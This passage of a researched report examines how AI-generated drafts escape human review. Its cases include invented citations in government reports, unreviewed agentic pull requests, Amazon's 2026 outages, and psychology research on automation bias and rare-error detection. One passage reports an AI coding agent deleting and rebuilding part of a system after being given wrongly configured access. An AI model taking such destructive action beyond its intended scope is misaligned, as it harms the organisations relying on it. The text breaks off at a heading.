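Checking by hand removes these false alarms, but Sakai and colleagues could still have missed fake journal articles or books, because they looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or their own conferences. They call their count a lower bound. Their field is also unusual because its researchers study language models and probably use them more than most. In biomedicine, the true share of affected papers is probably above one in 277, but I would not trust any single figure until someone checks a random sample of the unmatched references by hand and publishes how many are fake.

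The three studies cover different fields and periods, but Zhao et al. and Sakai et al. both found that the number of invented references rose steeply up to 2025. Neither study can show whether it has kept rising in 2026.

### What a false reference implies about the rest of the document

Deloitte wrote in its corrected report that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". DEWR also said that the substance of the review stood and the recommendations had not changed. A critic in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) responded that nobody could trust the recommendations, because AI had done "the core analysis".

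Neither side has shown that it is right. Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI, but that doesn't establish that AI did the core analysis. Deloitte also kept its recommendations, but that isn't evidence that they are sound, since the firm had an obvious interest in keeping them.

Whether the invented references undermine a finding depends on the evidence for it. If Deloitte's staff found a mismatch by comparing the system's code with its specification, a false citation to a law professor's book doesn't affect that finding. The invented quotation from a judge is more worrying, because the review was supposed to measure the system against the law. Readers should at least want the legal parts checked again.

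One useful test is to ask the author for the source behind the claim. If an AI tool garbled a real citation, the author can usually supply the correct one. If the author has to search for a new source, the claim came first and somebody added the citation for show. The claim may still be true, but readers were misled about how the author knew it. Rudge suspected something like this at Deloitte and argued that the original claims had lacked solid evidence.

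The South African department at first responded as Deloitte had, maintaining that the discrepancies did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider. Malatsi then withdrew the whole draft. Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces his statement, which said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue".

The department's first position has some support. Fasken, a law firm, expects the policy's direction to stay much the same because the draft built on a framework the government issued in August 2024. The invented references probably didn't persuade anyone in government to adopt a proposal. But Daily Maverick found that they affected three of the policy's six pillars, and the public would have taken the references as evidence for those pillars. Malatsi's decision seems right to me because the document was meant to let people judge the government's reasoning.

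A false reference also casts doubt on the others, because an author who didn't open one source may not have opened the rest. The Next Web noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether the remaining references in the South African draft were genuine. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references in research papers tend to name prolific and highly cited authors, and that the real references in the same papers also tend to do so. Whoever wrote these papers probably took many of the real references from a model too.

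A fake reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author can copy one from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI, and they advise against penalizing authors for a false reference alone. The Chilean document, if it did contain fakes, would be an example of such copying. Allegations of fake references also don't always lead to a finding of misconduct. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, who had disputed allegations that her book contained hallucinated references.

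Replacing every fake reference with a real one doesn't make a document reliable, because a real source may not support the claim it is attached to. Zhao and colleagues believe this error is more common than invented titles, but their method can't detect it. Somebody has to read the sources to check for it in Deloitte's report or the new South African draft.

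## Generated code merged without review

Software teams keep better records of their checks than newspapers or ministries do. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, keeps the comments and approvals on each proposed change, so researchers can count how many AI-written changes have no recorded review. They have more trouble finding out whether somebody looked at those changes without leaving a record, and whether skipping the review did any harm.

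### The path of a code change

A developer writes a change, or has an AI tool write it, in a separate copy of the project's code. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. If an AI coding agent wrote the change, the proposal is called an agentic pull request.

Next, a server usually runs automated tests, which catch only the faults that somebody wrote a test for. In a language such as Python, a line that refers to something nonexistent causes no error until it runs, so a test that never runs that line will pass.

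A reviewer, normally a developer who didn't write the change, reads the edited lines and either asks for corrections or approves the change. Many teams also use AI reviewers, which leave comments. Somebody then merges the pull request into the shared code. Some projects require a second person to approve it first, while others let developers merge their own work.

Users see the change only after the team deploys it, which means installing the new version on the computers that run the software. Many companies deploy automatically soon after a merge, so the review is often the last time a person can stop a bad change.

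If the new version fails, the team can revert the change by merging another one that undoes it, which a newspaper can't do with a printed page. But reverting doesn't recover what was lost during the failure, such as orders a shop missed while its checkout was down.

### Code that its authors did not understand

Programmers can leave comments in code, which are notes that the computer ignores. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript projects on GitHub for comments that mention an AI tool, and found 6,540 distinct comments from November 2022 to July 2025. They searched these for words such as TODO and FIXME, which developers use to flag unfinished work. After they removed false hits, 81 comments remained.

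Some of these developers admit that they don't understand the code. One kept a function that GitHub's Copilot had suggested and added, "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for searching text). Another wrote that the code was "totally GPT generated and I'm not sure it works". A third noted, "Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT".

In 17 of the 81 comments (21%), the developer had put off testing. Al Mujahid and Imran compare this with about 2% in an earlier study of such admissions in ordinary code. Developers doubted that the AI's code was complete or correct in 34 comments, and blamed the AI for a fault in 22. But in 19 comments, they had used the AI to improve older code or to write missing tests.

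The studios in the game cases apparently lost track of which images were temporary, but these programmers labeled their drafts, and the drafts still ended up in the project's code. A TODO comment doesn't change how a program runs, so it won't keep a draft out of the project unless the team uses an automated check that blocks merging code with TODO comments.

These 81 comments can't show how often developers add code they don't understand. The sample is small, and the search was not limited to widely used projects, so some comments may come from hobby projects with no reviewers and hardly any users. The sample also leaves out developers who didn't write down their doubts or who failed to notice a reason for doubt.

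### How many agentic pull requests have a recorded review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agentic pull requests in popular GitHub repositories (those with at least 100 stars). They found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests, and only AI agents had reviewed another 23%. The remaining 16% had visible human participation.

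Duma and colleagues also compared agentic and human-written pull requests in the same repositories and found almost no difference in neglect. The figures above may therefore not show that people neglect AI-written code in particular.

| | Agentic, all popular repositories | Agentic, repositories with both kinds | Human-written, repositories with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
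| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In repositories with both human-written and agentic pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. The high overall figure comes from the remaining repositories, where about 74% of agentic pull requests had no recorded review. The study has no human-written pull requests from those repositories, so it can't show whether their developers review each other's code more often than agents' code.

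In repositories with both agentic and human-written pull requests, 26% of the human comments on agentic ones were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. The remaining comments weren't all careful criticism either, since the team counted a brief "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

Duma and colleagues also don't say they limited their sample to merged pull requests. If a project closes an unreviewed pull request without merging it, the draft doesn't reach the finished product. The 61% therefore can't be taken as the share of merged AI code that nobody reviewed.

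Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged pull requests over time in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agentic pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly what it had been all along for human-written pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, then began to review it much as they review other people's.

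This is encouraging, but the team warns against relying on it too much. They cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers became less careful with agents' code over time, approving more and commenting less. Their own results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agentic pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

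We can count the developer who instructed an agent as an independent reviewer of the agent's work, or as an author reviewing their own. Agentic pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones under the first definition, and less under the second. The second seems closer to the truth for catching drafts. Someone who writes code by hand has to think about each line, so a reviewer is the second person to consider it, but if only the instructing developer looks at an agent's code, they are the first person to consider it.

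The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Duma and colleagues used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that other researchers first described in July 2025. Many of those pull requests therefore probably date from the period when Agarwal and colleagues also found little review. The rest of the gap may come from differences in what each team counts as a review.

### What a missing review can mean

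Duma and colleagues classify every pull request without comments as unreviewed, and they acknowledge that this includes any that somebody read and approved without commenting. At a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, about half of all pull requests had a human approval but no written comments.

Developers may also check the code before opening the pull request, which leaves no trace on GitHub. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, in which 89.8% said they regularly verify AI-generated code. Most (78.1%) said they review it by hand, and fewer use automated tests. The respondents were volunteers describing their own diligence, so the true share is probably lower, but it is unlikely that nearly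 all of them were wrong.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agentic pull requests by hand, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. In 288 of them (79.1%), they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a correction or made one. Reading the individual discussions doesn't settle why. The code may have been good from the start, or perhaps nobody read it closely enough to object.

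They also inspected 353 rejected pull requests and could find no reason for the rejection in 117 of them. Developers who reject code without explanation may well approve it without comment too, so the lack of comments on a merged pull request is weak evidence that nobody reviewed it.

Approved code can be mistaken for reviewed code, because an approval takes one click and the record is the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or never opened it.

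### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence about what happens when there is more AI-written code than reviewers can check comes from He and colleagues. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company gave the outside researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

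The developers reached the target after ten months. An active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-authored. AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues estimated that it had multiplied output by about 1.5 when they compared developers only with coworkers in the same month.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

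The percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. Human reviewers also left written comments on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total grew much faster.

Some of the unreviewed changes are not escapes, because toward the end of the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A company that decides certain changes don't need a human reviewer has changed its policy, and the results depend on how well the AI reviewers work. But when an overloaded reviewer approves code without reading it, the company believes that someone checked it.

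The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even though merging code without review might be expected to cause many more failures. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-authored changes. In the week or two after merging one, the same developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in that repository than a new feature.

### Whether reverts are a good measure of harm

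He and colleagues consider this result evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower or less visible damage. Their caution is justified, because a lot of damage never leads to a revert.

The number of reverts can grow even if the share of pull requests that are reverted does not. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4. For a manager judging code quality, this is good news, because a smaller share of the code fails. But customers care about how often the product breaks, and if each revert represents one failure, it broke more often.

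The figures also don't show whose code failed, because the study counts pull requests that are themselves reverts and doesn't trace each one back to the change it undid. Reverts are less common among AI-authored pull requests than among others, but this only means that developers seldom label a revert as AI-authored, not that AI code is reverted less often.

Developers also repair many faults by correcting the faulty line instead of reverting the change, and these repairs appear in the records as ordinary bug fixes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold at the company, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the developers were clearing old bugs, which AI makes easier, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The check on the following two weeks slightly favors the first explanation, but it would miss any bug that took longer to surface or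 that another developer fixed.

A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, so reverts have the same weakness as incident lists. Counting them also gives a misspelled button the same weight as a six-hour outage. Reverts are a reasonable measure of sudden, obvious breakage, but to find other problems, researchers have to look for faults in the code itself.

### How long problems survive

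In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of edits) from five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. They checked the files before and after each commit with static analysis software, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They attributed a problem to the commit if it appeared only afterward, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the same problem was still in the latest version of the project.

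About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Most of these (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% could make the program fail or work incorrectly, and 4.7% were security risks.

Of the 464,900 problems that the team could follow, 22.7% were still there at the end.

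| Time since the AI introduced the problem | Problems followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of these problems that remsain in the code is about the same for those older than nine months as for those under three months. If developers kept fixing them at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest would remain. This suggests that developers make most of their fixes fairly soon and that the remaining problems tend to stay. The comparison is rough because the groups come from different projects and different versions of the tools.

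The checks missed errors that would have been obvious to anyone who ran the affected lines. The coding agent Devin added a call to the web-scraping tool Firecrawl that used an undefined variable named "cache", and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In Intel's camera software librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the error stayed for about three weeks.

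In both projects, a developer fixed the bug by correcting the code instead of reverting it. If the company in He and colleagues' study had handled these bugs the same way, its count of reverts would not have included them.

The survival figures have serious limits. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 99 problems by hand and found that 14% were false alarms and that the software had misjudged whether the problem survived in 15%. Some problems may have disappeared without anyone noticing them, because developers deleted or rewrote the code for other reasons. The team also searched all branches, the separate copies in which developers prepare changes, so some of the commits may never have reached the shared code. Problems in those commits would count as having disappeared, which could make the survival rate too low.

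The study has no comparable figures for code that people wrote. Human programmers also leave unused variables in place for years, and 22.7% may be better or worse than their record. AI commits also removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 security risks for each one they removed. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that many faults in AI-written code get past whatever checks these projects have, and that a substantial minority stay for months.

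### Amazon's outages in March 2026

None of these studies connects an unreviewed change to a large failure. In March 2026, news reports suggested such a link at Amazon, whose shopping website and app had gone down for nearly six hours early that month. Customers could not check out or see prices. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that more than 22,000 users complained on the outage tracker Downdetector, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

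The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported on a briefing note for a March 10 meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many systems or customers. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

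Amazon disputed this in a statement on its website. It said the meeting reviewed several unrelated outages from one week, only one of which involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread too far. It didn't say whether this was the six-hour outage.

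The note and Amazon's statement could both be accurate. The note covered several months, while the statement covers one week. Also, a change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is "AI-assisted" even if the AI didn't write the code.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon's managers may have found the reference embarrassing, or found that it was wrong. Only the incident reports could settle this, and Amazon hasn't released them.

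Even if the rest of Amazon's statement is true, its claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to accept, because an AI tool gave false advice and an engineer acted on it without checking a current source. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, was unconvinced by the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice. Amazon is right that a well-built system should limit the damage from such a mistake, but the system's failure to do so was a second failure, in addition to the use of unchecked advice.

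The public evidence does not prove that the outages were a case of generated code merged without review, but the OECD's incident monitor records them as one. Its entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), has a summary labelled "AI generated". The entry states as fact that inadequate review of AI-generated code disrupted both the store and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Amazon denies both claims.

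The mention of AWS may come from a separate dispute. The Financial Times had earlier reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025, and that it deleted and rebuilt part of a system, interrupting a cost calculator for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning incorrect access permissions. That would make the incident a failure of access control rather than a failure to catch a bad draft in review.

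### Amazon's new controls

The reports also disagree about what Amazon did next. According to the Financial Times, the briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Techzine presented this as a new rule that applied from then on. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and it told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers don't need such a sign-off. Without the note, outsiders can't tell whether the newspaper misread a proposal or Amazon dropped the rule.

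More detail is available on a second control, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that directly affect shoppers, which NDTV reports citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Engineers working on these systems must document each change and get two people to review it before deployment. This would fit the briefing note's plan, which Roytburg quotes from CNBC, to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store.

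The two-reviewer rule doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial. As NDTV describes it, the rule depends on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether the engineer used AI. This makes it easier to enforce than the disputed sign-off rule. An engineer who asks a chatbot a question and types the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted, and nobody else could tell.

A second reviewer helps only if both reviewers read the change, and doubling the number of reviews adds work for people who may already be overloaded. The rule also might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon attributes to AI advice, because a change based on an outdated wiki page can look reasonable to two reviewers who don't know the page is outdated. The requirement to document changes could help more here if engineers have to record where their information came from.

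## Why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

In most of the cases so far, nobody opened the source or read the code. But people also approve bad drafts they have read, as the editors of CNET's explainers and Rosenbaum's book did. Psychologists studied missed errors like these long before chatbots existed, and newer experiments test how well people check AI output.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. The review also summarizes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other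 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Other studies found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one 38 times (7%) and a wrong answer to a correct one 29 times. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

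Participants in these two studies gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An editor who receives a draft has no earlier answer to defend, so editors probably accept errors more often than the participants did.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to an ordinary fact-check. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants had to decide whether a statement accompanying each table was correct, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted the errors.

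Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they couldn't recognize without understanding the rules for counting emissions. All participants had the table and the rules on the same screen as the statement, so an editor who first has to find the source will probably do worse.

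In one study, half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they called a statement wrong. They objected less often than the others and let more errors through, apparently to save themselves work. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. The best predictor of who caught errors was a survey that some participants had taken a week earlier. Participants with a low opinion of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct statements.

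Telling reviewers that AI produced the work has had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with code. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision labeled as the work of either a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair generated code, and those who knew it came from a model put more effort into some of the checking and did better. The students had to work on the code, while the developers only had to accept or reject it, which may explain why the information helped only the students.

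### Errors that seldom appear

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff replicated this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 people who looked for tools among pictures of other objects. The ten who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. They missed this many even though the researchers had warned them that tools would be rare and told them not to answer "absent" automatically.

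The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which people saw the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips matter in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

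People who are good at finding common problems may still miss rare ones. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

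Invented references are rare, making up under 2% of references in each archive that Zhao and colleagues studied. A copy editor may correct misspelled names every day but rarely see an invented source.

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over directly to reviewing drafts, because the participants had to spot something in a picture. Someone who looks up every reference will find the fake one however rare it is. Rarity probably has more effect on whether reviewers look up references at all, since someone who has checked 500 and found them all genuine has little reason to expect the next one to be fake.

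When a better model makes fewer errors, reviewers miss a larger share of those that remain, so the number that get through falls by less than the number the model makes. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, tools were five times rarer in the 2% condition than in the 10% condition, but the number that people missed per 1,000 images fell only by a factor of three, from 19 to about 6.

Mind wandering may be the main reason people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that there was no target,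 so spending a long time on a review doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer was paying attention.

### Seeing the same material every day

Désilets said his team had grown so used to its AI portraits that it no longer noticed what they were. This is habituation, which means reacting less to something after seeing it repeatedly. The baggage screener's problem is different because each bag is new, whereas the team saw the same pictures for years.

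There is little experimental evidence on why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that people became 10.2 percentage points worse at detecting fakes as they tired over a long test, and that greater suspicion did not make them more accurate. But the study measured the effect of tiredness, not of familiarity with a particular image.

Yu and colleagues found that individual code reviewers approve more and comment less as they see more of an agent's work. This evidence is closer to daily practice, but even this pattern could have another cause, since the reviewers may have correctly learned that the agent's code was usually fine.

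If reviewers miss errors because they have grown used to the work, giving them more time won't help much. Someone who has never seen it is more likely to notice the errors, as players did when they quickly picked out the portraits in *1666: Amsterdam*.

### Polish that no longer shows care

Reviewers have long used the quality of a paper's writing to guess how much care went into the rest. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that this did no harm when good writing took effort, but that generative AI means good writing no longer indicates care. He proposes that human reviewers judge a short summary of each paper while models verify the data and rerun the analysis. His essay offers no data, but other research supports parts of the argument.

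In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated how likely various news texts were to be machine-written, and gave human and machine writing almost the same ratings. Yet in interviews and surveys, people say they look for bad writing. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had encountered hallucinations said they recognized them mainly by their poor quality. But they could describe only the hallucinations they had noticed, and they would have missed well-written ones.

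Moderators at arXiv stop some invented references only because they reject the manuscripts for other faults. If authors use AI to fix those faults, the moderators will have less reason to reject the manuscripts.

Many programmers say they are warier of AI-written code than of human-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and 64.9% said they initially trust an AI-authored pull request less than a human one. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

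These are survey answers. When Duma and colleagues looked at actual reviews, they found that people were more likely to give direct feedback on human-written changes than on AI-written ones. Their data are older than the survey, though, and reviewers may have become more careful since.

### Relying on somebody else's check

Other reviewers look at the document but rely on a colleague to find the errors. The judge in Payne's case, for example, apparently relied on the prosecutor who drafted the order to check the citations. In the formula for several checks, such a reviewer's miss rate is close to 1 for anything they assume the colleague has checked.

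*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verify AI-generated citations. In the same survey, 42% copy ready-made bibliography entries without checking them, and 77% of reviewers don't check references thoroughly.

The first two answers are compatible, because a researcher may copy an entry from a database and see no need to verify it. But Google Scholar now has entries for works that don't exist. If the author trusts the database and the reviewer trusts the author, a fake reference can get through even though both followed their usual habits.

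Code reviewers can also rely too much on automated tests, particularly if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. The programmers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues seem aware of this risk. They trusted test coverage less for AI-authored changes than for human-written ones, and 55.2% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient evidence for an AI-authored change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They were also twice as likely to pause a review of an AI-authored change because nobody clearly owned it (29.3% against 14.6%).

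Asking who has checked what is an easy remedy for this problem. It lets people find out that the check they were counting on never took place, and it doesn't require them to become more attentive.

### Twice the work in the same time

Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a day to review 20 items, or 15 minutes for each. If AI doubles the number of items to 40, each gets 7.5 minutes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a second paper on the same survey, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that 77.8% of reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

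Each item gets as good a check as before only if the reviewer can do in 7.5 minutes what used to take 15. That is possible if the items are shorter, software does part of the check, or the reviewer previously had time to spare. But AI drafts can also take longer to review. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, which found that doctors may spend more time editing an AI-drafted reply than they would spend writing one themselves.

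Even an equally good check would let more errors through in total. The number of bad items that escape each day is

n × e × m

where n is the number of items, e is the share that contain an error, and m is the share of those that the reviewer misses. If n doubles, e × m has to halve to keep the number of escapes the same.

When reviewers run out of time, m gets worse too. Suppose each item is a paper with 39 references, one paper in ten contains one fake reference, and looking up a reference takes a minute. The reviewer spends all 300 minutes looking up references chosen at random.

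| | 20 papers a day | 40 papers a day |
|---|---|---|
| References looked up per paper | 15 | 7.5 |
| Fakes that arrive | 2 | 4 |
| Fakes caught, on average | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Fakes that escape, on average | 1.23 | 3.23 |

The reviewer makes 300 lookups either way, so they catch the same number of fakes and miss all the additional ones. To bring the number missed back to 1.23 a day, the share of papers with a fake would have to fall from 10% to about 4%.

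Time matters this much because a lookup takes a fixed amount of it. It matters less for tasks that depend on judgment. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* abandoned correct answers for wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although their estimates were further off when they had to hurry. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, total time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated. Slower participants caught more errors once the researchers controlled for other differences between people, but they also raised more false alarms.

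Human review had fallen behind at the company that He and colleagues studied, but its developers did not have to fix AI-labeled changes disproportionately often. This is a partial counterexample, though the team calls the result only suggestive.

### Whether more staff would solve the problem

Most of these failings are much older than generative AI, so one could reasonably conclude that the problem isn't new and organizations just need enough qualified reviewers.

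Reviewers with enough knowledge and time can correct most of the errors in a bad draft. The review *For the record* reports that doctors who checked notes drafted by speech-recognition software reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors presumably remembered the appointments, an advantage that an editor checking a stranger's quotations doesn't have. *For the record* also warns that omissions are harder to find, because nothing on the page is wrong.

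Expertise also seems to protect people from automation bias when they work in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks suited to their field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The radiologists in Dratsch's study are a clear exception, because they followed wrong suggestions even when reading mammograms.

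More staff would also fix the arithmetic. A second reviewer with another 300 minutes would bring the time per item back to 15 minutes.

Extra people and time have helped less when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short runs in which targets were common and telling people whether they had found them. Becker and colleagues report that later results on pairs of searchers are mixed, so a second reader may help in some settings.

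Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among similar shapes. The students found more of the rare targets when the researchers added 50 extra searches with a known target and feedback, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the extra searches work by making people expect targets more often, and that they help mainly with targets that resemble those in the extra searches. Many countries already require airports to insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

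A journal or newsroom could similarly plant a few invented references or altered quotations in the drafts its reviewers read. Whether this would work for text is uncertain, and an organization that already has two independent readers may gain little. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not help readers find more cancers than double screening did. Planting errors also creates a new risk, because any that nobody removes before release will end up in the finished product.

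## Marking drafts so that software can block them

Extra reviewers, more time and planted errors are meant to help people notice bad drafts. Marking can work even if nobody notices anything. Whoever makes a draft immediately marks it as temporary, the mark stays with the file, and a program blocks the release of anything with the mark.

The program checks for tags, not quality or truth, so it will block a beautiful painting tagged as temporary and pass an invented reference that nobody tagged. Marking therefore suits work that its maker knows is a draft, such as placeholder art, trial code or a list of references to look up later.

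### Ugly placeholders

The simplest mark is one that people can't overlook. Josh Sawyer wants placeholders to look absurdly temporary. In a post that Aftermath reproduces, he said the placeholders in his teams' past games included an icon of the dog from the "doge" meme, hot pink versions of characters, and their CEO's head.

Australian developers describe similar habits in ScreenHub's *What local game developers really think about using GenAI artworks as ‘placeholders’*. Every character in the adventure game *Parasensor* starts as a badly drawn picture of the studio's mascot. The game's director, Mickey Krekelberg, wants placeholders so ugly that the artists won't let the studio ship them. T-Dog Extreme, who is making the game *Clownbaby*, says developers often make placeholders cyan or magenta because "even the sad Unity grey can sneak past you" (Unity is a widely used game engine).

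An ugly placeholder also gives the team a reason to replace it. Mads Mackenzie, who works on the visual novel *Drăculești*, says that if a placeholder is too good, the team will be tempted to keep it. Mackenzie compares this to film music, where composers who have to replace a temporary track often write something very close to it.

### The case for realistic temporary art

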